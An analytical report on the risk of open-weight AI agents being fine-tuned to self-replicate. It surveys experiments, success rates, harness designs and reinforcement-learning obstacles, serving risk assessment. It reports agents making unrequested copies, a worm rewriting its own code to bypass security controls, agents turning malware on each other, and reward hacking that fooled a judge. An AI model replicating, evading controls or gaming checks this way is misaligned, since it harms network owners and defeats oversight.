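# The risk that malicious actors fine-tune open-weight AI agents to replicate autonomously

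## What autonomous replication is and who might train a model for it

An AI agent replicates autonomously when it gets a working copy of itself running on another machine without human help, and the copy can then do the same. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026), a paper from the research group Palisade, notes that the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the evaluation organisation METR treat this as a key capability in scenarios where people lose control of an AI system. Those scenarios usually begin with a system that escapes from its developer. More simply, a person could download one of the capable models that several companies publish, train it further to replicate, and set it loose deliberately.

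The closest existing parallel is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2017: WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya, which did more than $10 billion of damage. Each worm had a fixed set of break-in methods, so owners could stop it by repairing the flaws those methods exploited. An agent could instead examine each machine it reaches and look for a way in. It might also bring its model along, which would make the model in effect part of the malware, according to *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from Anthropic.

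### Open weights, agents and further training

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly small program that runs them. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, customers send in requests, and the company can refuse them, limit them or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model themselves, modify it and share copies, and the developer cannot take it back.

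An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work towards a goal in many steps. To sort a folder of invoices, for example, it lists the files, opens one, renames it, checks the result and goes on to the next. The software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results is called the harness, and an agent's performance depends heavily on it. Guan and colleagues observe that small models tend to repeat failed attacks and lose track of passwords they found earlier. Their harness compensated by keeping notes, breaking the job into stages and supplying reference material when the model needed it. The model was an ordinary open-weight release from 2025 that fitted on one graphics processor (GPU), and the researchers did not train it further.

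Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and it costs far less than training one from scratch. In its simplest form, the trainer supplies examples for the model to imitate. A hotel chain, for example, might use several thousand of its best replies to guests to teach a model their tone. Reinforcement learning needs no such examples. The model attempts a task many times, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. With a verifiable reward, a program produces the score by checking the outcome. A program can easily check a sudoku solution, but it is hard to write one that judges a wedding speech. A training environment combines simulated tasks with this automatic check.

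Malicious actors may fine-tune a model to stop it from refusing harmful requests, or to make it better at carrying them out. Air and colleagues assume that fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's safety training. It is harder to determine whether fine-tuning can make a model much more skilled, and the size of the risk depends largely on whether it can.

### What counts as replication

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes the weights, the agent's code and the supporting software it needs to run. People also use the term for achievements well short of this, and for one well beyond it.

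Copying a model's files is the easiest part of replicating it. Any backup program can move the weights, although they are large. Those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest open-weight model that Air and colleagues tested, take up about 119 gigabytes. A working copy also needs suitable hardware and software on the new machine. In the same tests, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B got its weights onto the target machine in 27 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse, but a working copy answered in only 16.

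An even stricter test is whether a copy can copy itself again. Air and colleagues count this separately, as chain replication, and they ended their demonstration after three hops. Guan and colleagues built a worm that reached as many as seven generations, on an isolated network where every machine had a planted weakness and none had active defences. It also matters which model the agent copied. Zhou and Freeman report that GLM-5.2, a very large open-weight model, completed replication from end to end in simplified tests. However, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device. Because GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, the result falls short of replication in the strict sense.

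To sustain itself, a population of agents must replace the copies that owners, defenders and breakdowns keep removing. As in an epidemic, its growth depends on R, the average number of working copies that each copy makes before it disappears. A starting group of N copies has about N × R^g descendants in generation g, so a hundred copies would leave about 11 in the tenth generation if R were 0.8 and about 620 if R were 1.2. A chain of copies in a laboratory shows that copying can happen, but not whether R would exceed one against real defences. Palisade has published a simulator that, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, produces 13,000 replicas within twelve hours. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets and the same success rate as in the laboratory, and Palisade presents the figure as an upper limit.

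Evaluators often test the individual steps of replication instead of the whole process. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with RepliBench, a set of tasks such as obtaining computing power and keeping access to it. AISI takes failure on these tasks as evidence that a model probably cannot replicate, but deliberately does not treat success on all of them as proof that it can, because the model may still fail to put them together. This caution seems justified, since Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

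### Copying the model or copying its instructions

Many agents consist of a few text files, which hold instructions and a memory of past work, and a harness that anyone can download. The model itself runs on a provider's servers for a fee. Such an agent can copy itself in seconds by copying the text files. Anthropic calls a malicious version an API-based replicator (an API is the connection through which software uses a provider's model). According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, it would steal people's credentials and run on commercial AI services at the victims' expense. Because it depends on the provider, the provider can cut it off if it can tell the agent's traffic from that of ordinary customers.

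A weight-based replicator carries its own model. It has to transfer gigabytes of weights and find machines that can run them, but no provider can switch it off. Some designs are mixed. In experiments by Guan and colleagues, copies on weak devices sent their queries to captured machines that had GPUs. Fine-tuning matters mainly for agents that run on weights their maker controls, because someone who has downloaded a model can train it for any purpose without permission.

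### Capability and propensity

Air and colleagues separate propensity, whether a system seeks to replicate, from capability, whether it would succeed if it tried. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that capability is a poor guide to propensity. They put 21 models in charge of online services, under heavy load or under threat of termination, gave no instruction to replicate, and counted how often each agent made more copies than the job required. More than half of the agents showed a marked tendency to do so. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both created copies in all ten trials of the load test, but the Qwen model made too many every time and the Claude model never did. The experiments are a poor test of capability, because the agents had permission to manage the machines and could make a copy with an ordinary administrative command.

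Other evidence on models' propensity to replicate depends just as much on circumstances. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic test in which agents with competing objectives turned self-replicating malware on one another. Air and colleagues cite a report from the British institute, whose evaluators saw no model try to replicate spontaneously, although scores for the capability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

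The absence of spontaneous replication attempts is reassuring about agents acting on their own initiative, but it is hardly relevant when someone launches an agent deliberately, because that person supplies the goal. Someone who uses an open-weight model also has the weights from the start, whereas a rogue system on a company's servers would first have to smuggle out its weights or recreate them. For a deliberate launch, the evidence needs to establish whether the agent can replicate autonomously.

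Propensity still matters, but less. A model that refuses is useless to the person launching it, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 first attempts in the Palisade tests. Fine-tuning can probably prevent such refusals. An obedient agent may also do things that its maker did not ask for. Guan and colleagues did not instruct their worm to alter its own code, but it sometimes did so to get around local security controls. Someone who wants a predictable tool would have reason to worry about this.

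### Who might do it

An individual could afford to run such an agent. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting hardware for their smaller models at $1–2 an hour, and the harnesses they used were free. Individuals' motives are less clear, but might include theft, mischief, notoriety or simple fascination. At least one developer has openly promoted software for self-copying agents because the idea appealed to him. The main attraction would be that the agent might break into machines that its owner could not. But someone who mostly wants money can use ordinary malware, which is small, familiar and available through an established criminal trade. A person without much skill would also struggle to train a model, or to notice when the training had gone wrong.

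A criminal group's motive for training such a model would be economic. Guan and colleagues argue that attackers have so far had to choose between tailoring an attack to one victim, which takes skilled people a lot of time, and using a worm to reach many victims with the same few methods. An AI worm might tailor its attacks to many victims, and because it would run on hijacked computers, each further infection would cost the attacker almost nothing. The argument is more convincing about costs than about income. Extortion requires somebody to pick victims who can pay, negotiate with them and collect the money, and an agent that nobody controls might not do any of this reliably. It would also be conspicuous. TechRadar reports Anthropic's view that such a worm must trade speed against stealth, since copying model files of several gigabytes to a newly infected device leaves a visible trace. Many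 groups would probably do better with agents that speed up their existing work and still take orders.

State-backed teams have the most resources but may have the least need for a self-replicating agent. Air and colleagues say the incentives for both state-aligned and criminal groups are offensive operations, sanctions evasion, intelligence collection, and keeping control of compromised systems while defenders try to clean them up. Autonomy is particularly useful for the last of these, because an agent that needs no outside instructions could carry on after defenders cut its link to the operators. But a state-backed team already employs specialists, so it would gain less skill from the agent than an individual would. Spies also tend to avoid attention, and a worm that chooses its own targets can do damage where its sponsor never intended any.

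Each of these actors would therefore have to weigh the loss of control. Without a command server, the police have no server to seize, but the maker can't redirect the agent or stop it. An actor who keeps the server has something closer to conventional malware, but more intelligent.

### What fine-tuning would have to add

People who release models or defend against them need to know how much fine-tuning would add to the best that an actor could already get from the unmodified model with a good harness. Air and colleagues think that fine-tuning a model for replication, or optimising a harness for a particular open-weight model, could plausibly raise success rates and lower the hardware requirement, but they tested neither.

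Training may improve a small model only slightly if a harness can supply most of the knowledge the model lacks, as Guan and colleagues suggest. It might well help more if the model's main problem is completing many steps without a mistake, as it was for the small models that Zhou and Freeman tested.

Open-weight models are also getting better at replication without being fine-tuned for it by malicious actors. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy in the 25 Palisade runs in which it did not refuse, while its successor of the same size did so in 4 of 31. Zhou and Freeman project that, at the historical rate of improvement, small models will match GLM-5.2's performance on their tests by the end of 2026. By the time an actor has spent months training a model, somebody else might have released an equally good one for free.

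## What open-weight agents already do without special training

An actor who downloads a capable model and gives it a good harness already has an agent that can copy itself under favourable conditions. Most of the evidence comes from four experiments published between March 2025 and October 2026, none of which involved training a model to replicate. The researchers did different parts of the work for the agent in each experiment, so comparing the success rates requires taking that help into account.

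### Copying to a machine that is already open

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University tested 32 open-weight models in the same harness for *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They told each model to replicate itself, gave it no procedure to follow, and allowed it ten attempts. The models ranged from under two billion to 123 billion parameters and came out between May 2024 and January 2025, so all of them are old by now.

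An attempt succeeded if the model and its agent program were both running on the target, answered queries, and would keep working if the original stopped. Eleven of the 32 systems managed this. The smallest had 14 billion parameters, few enough for a personal computer, and succeeded in one of ten attempts. The success rate rose to 70% at 123 billion parameters. Size probably doesn't fully explain the increase, since Air and colleagues cite the same research group for a 70% success rate with a model of 32 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues found replication only in models that averaged above 39 on LiveBench, a public benchmark of general ability. Models seem to have gained the ability to replicate as they became more capable in general, without anyone training them for it.

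The agents had a great advantage because they already had access to the target, a container (an isolated software environment) on a server in the laboratory. But the researchers had installed only basic software on it, so each agent had to find out what was missing and install it. Some attempts succeeded even in further tests where the target had restricted network access, incomplete tools or too little disk space.

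OpenAI and Google DeepMind had found less cause for concern in stronger models, which completed few of the component tasks in the companies' own replication tests. The harness may explain some of the difference. The Fudan harness made the model state what it still lacked and plan three steps ahead. According to Pan and colleagues, the companies published too little about their own harnesses for anyone to compare them. The companies also used different tasks, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. But a poor result with one harness is weak evidence that a model cannot replicate.

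### Breaking in before copying

Air and colleagues tested agents without the access that the Fudan agents had. They gave each agent one instruction, to gain control of a named server and install a working copy there, and no human help after that. The server ran a web application with a single planted weakness. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests, whether or not it could replicate further.

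The open-weight models copied themselves. Anthropic's Claude models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The table gives the number of runs that reached each stage, excluding refusals.

| Model | Runs without refusal | Gained full control of the target | Got the weights onto it | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
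| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

Claude Opus 4 gained control in every run but produced a working copy only twice. The break-in was too easy to separate strong models from weak ones, and most of the difference between them came from the installation. These runs are therefore poor evidence of how well the models would break into ordinary servers, but better evidence of whether they can set up a model on a machine they already control.

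The Qwen models failed at different points. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B failed most often at the handover. After the break-in, the agent was supposed to launch a second agent to do the copying, but it did so in only 15 of the 30 runs in which it had control. Every time the weights transferred successfully, the copy worked. Qwen3.6-27B almost always completed the handover and the transfer, but then often failed to get the model running. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of room for their working notes, rather than to a lack of ability. If they are right, a better harness might make many of the failed runs succeed without any training.

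These percentages allow only a rough comparison between models. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are about 22–47% for Qwen3.6-27B and 10–33% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, so the smaller model's lead could be partly luck. The Claude models also used a different harness, in which a single agent did the whole job and no handover could fail, which may explain some of Opus 4.6's advantage.

Excluding refusals from the success rate makes sense if an actor can remove them, but it leaves out the most obvious gain that fine-tuning could bring. If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 124 runs, or 7%. Removing every refusal would multiply that rate by about 2.6, assuming the refused runs would have succeeded as often as the others. For Qwen3.6-27B, which refused much less often, the rate would rise by a factor of only about 1.2. Refusals also depended on how the researchers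 worded the request, not only on training.

### Copies of copies

Air and colleagues tested whether the copies could replicate in turn. They saved the state of a machine that an agent had set up, restarted it as the attacker, and gave it a new target with a different type of weakness. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 10 of 114 runs at this second hop (9%) and in 6 of 94 at the third (6%). It gained full control of the target in about 95% of runs at both hops, so harder break-ins did not cause the decline. As at the first hop, most runs failed during the handover or the installation.

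If every copy made exactly one attempt at these rates, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three hops. Refusals would lower that fraction further, since the model refused in 327 of 421 runs at the third hop and in none at the second. A real agent could try more than once and target more than one machine.

In most of these runs, the researchers started each new attacker themselves. When the agents had to do this, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 1 of 16. The researchers also let Qwen3.6-27B run unattended across four rented machines on three continents, where it completed three hops in 2 hours 41 minutes. This shows that the process also works outside containers, but one chain is too few to estimate a success rate.

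Air and colleagues acknowledge that they made parts of the task easy. Each application had one simple weakness and none of the protections a real company would normally add. It also stored login details for the underlying machine, which real web applications rarely do. The target had a suitable GPU and enough disk space, and the researchers gave the agent its name at the start. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and suitably equipped, and they did not test agents on this.

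In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, described the result as "more a worm with a planner attached". He meant this to calm talk of machine consciousness, but a worm with a planner is roughly what a malicious actor would want.

### A week inside a vulnerable network

The Palisade agents had one target at a time. Guan and colleagues, led from the University of Toronto, instead released their worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows systems and simulated smart devices, and left it alone for seven days. They repeated this 15 times and counted the weaknesses the worm correctly identified, the machines on which it gained administrator rights, and the machines on which it launched an independent copy of the agent.

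On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The chains of copies averaged about five generations. The worm also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training data ended, by reading published advisories while it ran. An agent that can look up new weaknesses depends less on what its model already knows, which probably makes fine-tuning on security knowledge less useful.

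Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, summarises the success rates of a single attack as about 80% for finding the weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for replicating afterwards, or about 37% for the whole sequence. The worm reached 62% of the machines because its copies kept retrying machines they had failed to infect. If attempts were independent, two per machine would be enough to reach about 60%. They probably aren't fully independent, since more than a third of the machines still had no copy after a week.

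The 88% is striking because the Palisade agents failed most often at installation. Guan and colleagues had given their agent ready-made tools for the replication steps, so the model did not have to work out each command. Many of its copies also had less to install, because only machines with a GPU received the language model. The average of 20.4 therefore includes many copies of the agent program without the weights, which would not count as full replication under the strict definition.

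The researchers also supplied some of the computing power. At the start of each run, the worm's model ran on GPU machines outside the network, representing machines it had captured earlier. The work shifted to machines inside the network as the worm captured GPUs there. The experiment shows that the worm can gain computing power by taking over machines, but not that it could have started without any.

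Guan and colleagues acknowledge that planting a weakness on every machine was artificial. Nothing was defending the network, and they deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. That seems right, because an agent that spends a week repeatedly attacking the same machines might not last long on a monitored network.

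### Setting up on unfamiliar devices

Corporate servers are relatively good hosts for a language model. Zhou and Freeman looked at cheap consumer devices, which are often badly secured but have little memory, in the study that Anthropic published on 12 October 2026. They wanted to know whether a model could get an AI system running on a device it had never seen. According to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, they left out the break-in because earlier work had already shown that small models could exploit weaknesses.

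The study included several experiments, which some press coverage conflated. In one, reported by Tom's Hardware, the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B successfully set up the software for running a language model on eight of nine types of hardware, which ranged from small hobbyist boards to servers. In another, the researchers showed that 15 television boxes costing about $55 each could jointly run a larger model, though extremely slowly. Neither experiment involved an agent spreading from one machine to another.

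Zhou and Freeman tested GLM-5.2 on eight emulated Android devices in Google's cloud, each with an administrative interface that required no login. The agent spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. This result is more consistent than any in the Palisade or Toronto experiments, but the agent met no resistance and only had to install a much smaller model. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, while the Llama model it installed has about one-hundredth as many parameters.

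*AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (Reuters, in The Straits Times) reports that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" completed the sequence. *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* (Cybernews) adds that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to do so, which suggests the stronger ones were closed. The smaller open-weight models could not finish unless GLM-5.2 directed them. They could ask a larger model for help but, as Tom's Hardware notes, made no meaningful use of that option.

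No model in the study was therefore both capable enough to complete the sequence and small enough to run on the devices it reached. The Llama copies could answer queries, but nothing suggests that they could have continued the spread without GLM-5.2. If someone had switched off GLM-5.2's separate server, the spread would presumably have stopped. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), the experiments also did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, which a model as large as GLM-5.2 would need in order to copy itself.

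### A baseline that moves without fine-tuning

Zhou and Freeman also let agents pass notes to their successors about what had worked and what had failed. With these notes, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate in setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. The model's weights did not change, so anyone who compared a fine-tuned model with the original 45% would credit the training with an improvement that a few pages of notes could have produced.

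The Toronto worm is evidence for the same point on a larger scale. Its success only partly supports Guan and colleagues' view that small models mainly lack information, because the worm's harness also checked whether the agent had really finished each stage and forced it to drop approaches that kept failing. Those features make up for weak judgement as well as missing knowledge.

Such a harness takes skill to build. The Toronto team were security and machine-learning researchers, and they have withheld the harness's details and restricted access to its code. Air and colleagues used general-purpose harnesses for the open-weight models. An individual with little expertise therefore starts from something like Air and colleagues' results, while a well-staffed group could start from something closer to the Toronto team's. Fine-tuning might help the individual more, but the individual is also less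 able to do it well.

Newer open-weight models can also do more without special training. Air and colleagues included closed models partly to estimate what open-weight ones would soon achieve, and the best of these, Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out four months later, in June, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help agents develop exploits, so an actor might need little or no fine-tuning to make it comply.

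GLM-5.2 would probably do well on the Palisade task, although none of these experiments tested it. But its size would make it much harder to copy itself. Air and colleagues already consider the need for a suitable GPU a severe limit on where Qwen3.5-122B-A10B can spread, and GLM-5.2 has about six times as many parameters. An actor choosing an open-weight model today therefore has to trade the model's capability against the number of machines that can run it.

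### A different kind of self-replicating model

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, November 2026), an artificial life paper, uses the same words in a different sense. Hintze investigates whether a language model can reproduce with inherited variation and so evolve. An agent that copies its weight file makes an exact duplicate, which leaves natural selection no variation to act on, so Hintze mostly studies other ways of reproducing.

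In the main experiments, the model passes on a piece of text, which Hintze calls a genome. The text is a program that trains a new model from scratch to write out the same text. The new model then writes it out in turn, occasionally with mistakes that serve as mutations. Most of these models have between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the Qwen models in the Palisade tests. They run in a closed software environment that executes the program for them and gives them no network access. They do not break into anything or look for new machines.

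Selection made the models better at copying themselves. In a population of 100, among the models that could reproduce at all, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% over 16 generations. The models had hardly any other ability. Hintze did evolve a controller for a simple game of catching falling blocks, and suggests that a small replicator selected to exploit a security weakness is feasible, but the paper includes no test of this.

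Hintze tried the method on a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which is tiny by current standards. The parent model taught its offspring by generating text for it to learn from. After about two days on a rented H200, a data-centre GPU, the offspring could reproduce the genome but had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard benchmarks. Copying the model file would have preserved everything at almost no cost, so a malicious actor who wants capable agents has no reason to choose the slower method.

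Hintze describes, but did not test, an agent that copies its weights and then fine-tunes the copy on a body of text that it inherits and alters. Successive copies might then improve at whatever helped them to spread, but each would need enough computing power for training as well as for running. None of the four replication experiments attempted this, and notes passed between copies might bring some of the same benefit with much less computation.

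### What each study establishes

| Study | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | 11 of 32 systems installed and started a working copy of themselves, including one with a 14-billion-parameter model | That the agents could have gained access to the target on their own, or that the copies could replicate in turn |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Unmodified open-weight models can break into a weak server and install themselves there, in up to 33% of runs; some copies can repeat the process | Success against defended systems, or the ability to find suitable targets |
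| Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | With an elaborate harness, a model on a single GPU can spread an agent to 62% of a vulnerable network in a week | Concealment, survival against active defenders, or a full copy of the model on every machine |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | A very large open-weight model can direct the spread of a small one across open, emulated devices; small models can set up AI software on most hardware types tested | A model copying itself from end to end, a break-in, or spread between real consumer devices |
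| Hintze, November 2026 | Very small models can reproduce through a text that trains their offspring, and can evolve | Anything about agents that spread between computers, or cheap reproduction of a capable model by this method |

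## Which parts of replication a computer can check

Reinforcement learning depends on scoring a very large number of attempts. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a paper on training models to write provably correct programs, cites a mathematics project in which the model answered 512 problems 16 times each at every training step, for a total of 8,192 answers per step. A person who spent a minute on each answer would need about 137 hours to score one step, and a training run has many steps. A program can score the answers by comparing them with a key, which takes very little computation.

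Whether someone can train a model to replicate therefore depends partly on whether a program can tell a successful attempt from a failed one.

### From checkable to trainable

Wei's blog essay on reinforcement learning, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that many tasks are much harder to do than to check. Engineers may need years to build a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Such a task ideally has five properties: people agree on what counts as a good solution, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and the check can rank better solutions above worse ones.

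Getting a copy to run on another machine seems to fit Wei's criteria well. A program can check within seconds whether the copy responds, and it can do this on many machines at once. Each check gives only a yes or no, but Wei points out that averaging over many examples produces a graded score. If the law holds, models should be trainable to replicate.

This argument requires that AI can be trained to do checkable tasks and that a computer can check replication, and both are only partly true. Wei supports the law by noting that AI has solved most easy-to-verify benchmarks. But Wei also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so popular benchmarks include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

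The law also covers only the time a check takes, not the time an attempt takes. Palisade's unattended chain of copies took almost an hour per hop. At that pace, 8,192 attempts would occupy a single machine for about ten months, however fast the checks were. An actor could finish sooner by using smaller steps and more machines.

### How evaluators have divided the task

*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues), a benchmark from AISI, divides replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, scored above 50% on 15 of the families and above 50% on the hardest versions of 9.

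These scores give the model ten attempts at a task and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that succeeded in only about 7% of single attempts would therefore pass the 50% mark. This is a generous measure of what an agent could do unaided, but a more useful guide to whether reinforcement learning could improve the agent, since training needs only occasional successes to start from.

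The models could rent machines from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and extract weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial services require and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat, but that the capability could soon emerge if the models improved in these areas or had human help.

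A malicious actor already has the weights and can help the agent by opening accounts and paying the first bills. Replicating onto new machines and persisting there are harder to do on the agent's behalf.

In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models also did worst at these parts, replicating and maintaining access, and best at obtaining money and computing power. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Scores rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by the summer of 2025, but these figures cover 11 of the 20 task families and end before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2. Opus 4.6's results in the Palisade tests suggest that the best models have since become much better at installing a model on a new machine, at least.

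*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure replication on a single scale. Eight models tried five tasks each and succeeded in 26 of the 40 attempts. The tasks left out obtaining money and computing power because these were too complex to simulate. An agent could also pass by copying its program without any weights, so a high score does not show replication in the strict sense.

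The overall scores are difficult to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed all five, yet they tied for first place. Gemini 2.5 Pro also completed all five and came last. Raizada and colleagues explain that the score rewards efficiency as well as success. Readers of a benchmark can check the number of tasks completed instead, but training a model on this score would push it towards whatever raised the score, including working faster but less reliably.

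### Where a check matches the aim

A program can immediately check whether some parts of replication succeeded. Other parts depend on people or on events over a long period, which a simulation can only imitate.

| Part of replication | How well a quick check captures the aim | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a copy to run on another machine | Well | Whether the copy can replicate in turn, which takes longer to establish |
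| Breaking into a machine | Well, within an exercise | Protections and defenders that the exercise lacks |
| Obtaining computing power | Partly | Whether a real provider would accept the customer and the payment |
| Earning money | Poorly | How real people would respond |
| Running for months | Poorly | Repairs, breakdowns and clean-ups during that time |
| Escaping notice | Poorly | What real analysts and monitoring systems would pick up |

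Profit is a clear measure of how well an agent makes money, but it is hard to train on because customers take time to respond and nobody can run thousands of real businesses at once. Evaluators use simulations instead. AISI's *RepliBench* simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible, and models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money.

Real people can be less accommodating. Anthropic let its model Claude run a vending business in its offices, while staff reviewed purchases and handled the goods. According to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, the business lost money and employees kept scamming it. One got $200 by telling Claude it had promised a discount earlier. Office staff testing a novelty are not typical customers, and newer models may be harder to fool. But anyone who simulates customers has to anticipate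 such tricks, or the agent won't learn to resist them.

Long-term survival is slow to check and depends on what defenders do. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reports figures for Mirai, a botnet of hijacked household devices. After 14 days, 92% of infections were gone where internet providers quarantined affected homes, compared with 74% where nobody notified the customers. A simulation can compress two weeks into minutes, but its builder must guess how quickly defenders react, and the agent will learn to survive defenders who react at that speed.

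Simulations are even weaker tests of concealment, because they show only whether an agent avoids the alarms that somebody put there. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the offensive security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares many of Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less worrying results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

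How much these gaps matter depends on the actor's aims. Someone who wants notoriety might be satisfied with a conspicuous agent that spreads for a day, and the parts of replication that a program can check well may be enough for that. A criminal group that wants steady income, or a state that wants lasting access, needs the parts that a program can check only poorly.

### When success is rare

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally. One common method compares a model's attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) used 919 training tasks, already few for such work, and the model learned mainly from those it solved some of the time. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, warns that the method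 cannot improve a model with a success rate of 0%.

More elaborate methods do not necessarily help. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compared four of them on a path-finding puzzle that the starting model could not solve. None ever earned a reward, not even the two that ran for about five times as long as the others. All four succeeded on a smaller version that the starting model already solved reasonably often.

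An agent with a long task can also fail before it produces anything to score. *VeriGraph* (2026), a paper on agents that analyse data, reports that many early attempts broke the required format or ended without a usable answer. Reinforcement learning became useful only after the model had been trained on worked examples.

Easier versions of a task offer a partial remedy. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reformulated difficult reasoning problems as simpler ones, and up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods. More than four-fifths of the hard problems remained unsolved.

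For replication, the size of this obstacle depends on the target. Qwen3.6-27B succeeds about a third of the time on Palisade's weak servers. At that rate, almost every set of 16 attempts would include both successes and failures, so training would have plenty of usable data. But the Palisade rates for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B imply that about one in a thousand attempts at a chain of three hops would succeed. At that rate, only about 1.6% of sets of 16 would contain any success.

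The rarity of success does little to prevent someone from training an agent to make single copies of itself on badly protected machines, but it probably makes training much harder for long chains of copies or well-defended targets. Practising the steps separately would produce more successes, but it would not necessarily teach the agent to combine them, which is where the small models in Zhou and Freeman's study failed.

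### Satisfying the check instead of the aim

If there is an easier way to score well than doing the task, the model may learn that instead. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*Gaia2* (2026), a paper on testing agents in simulated environments, reports that in its training experiments an agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its output until the language model judging it accepted wrong results. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) lists other cases from well-known benchmarks, including agents that exploited a software project's version history. Programming tests are vulnerable because they examine only the final code, not how the agent arrived at it (*The Verification Horizon*, 2026).

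A replication check could go wrong in the same way. If it required only an answer from the copy, it would count each Llama copy in Zhou and Freeman's study as a full success, even though GLM-5.2 did the spreading.

When a model rarely succeeds at a task, rewarding partial progress can help it learn but can also make gaming worse, because each added reward is another score the model can raise without achieving the aim. In the formal verification experiments, the researchers gave partial credit for programs that merely compiled. This gave the model enough successes to learn from, but it also encouraged the model to write templates aimed at compiling instead of solving the problem.

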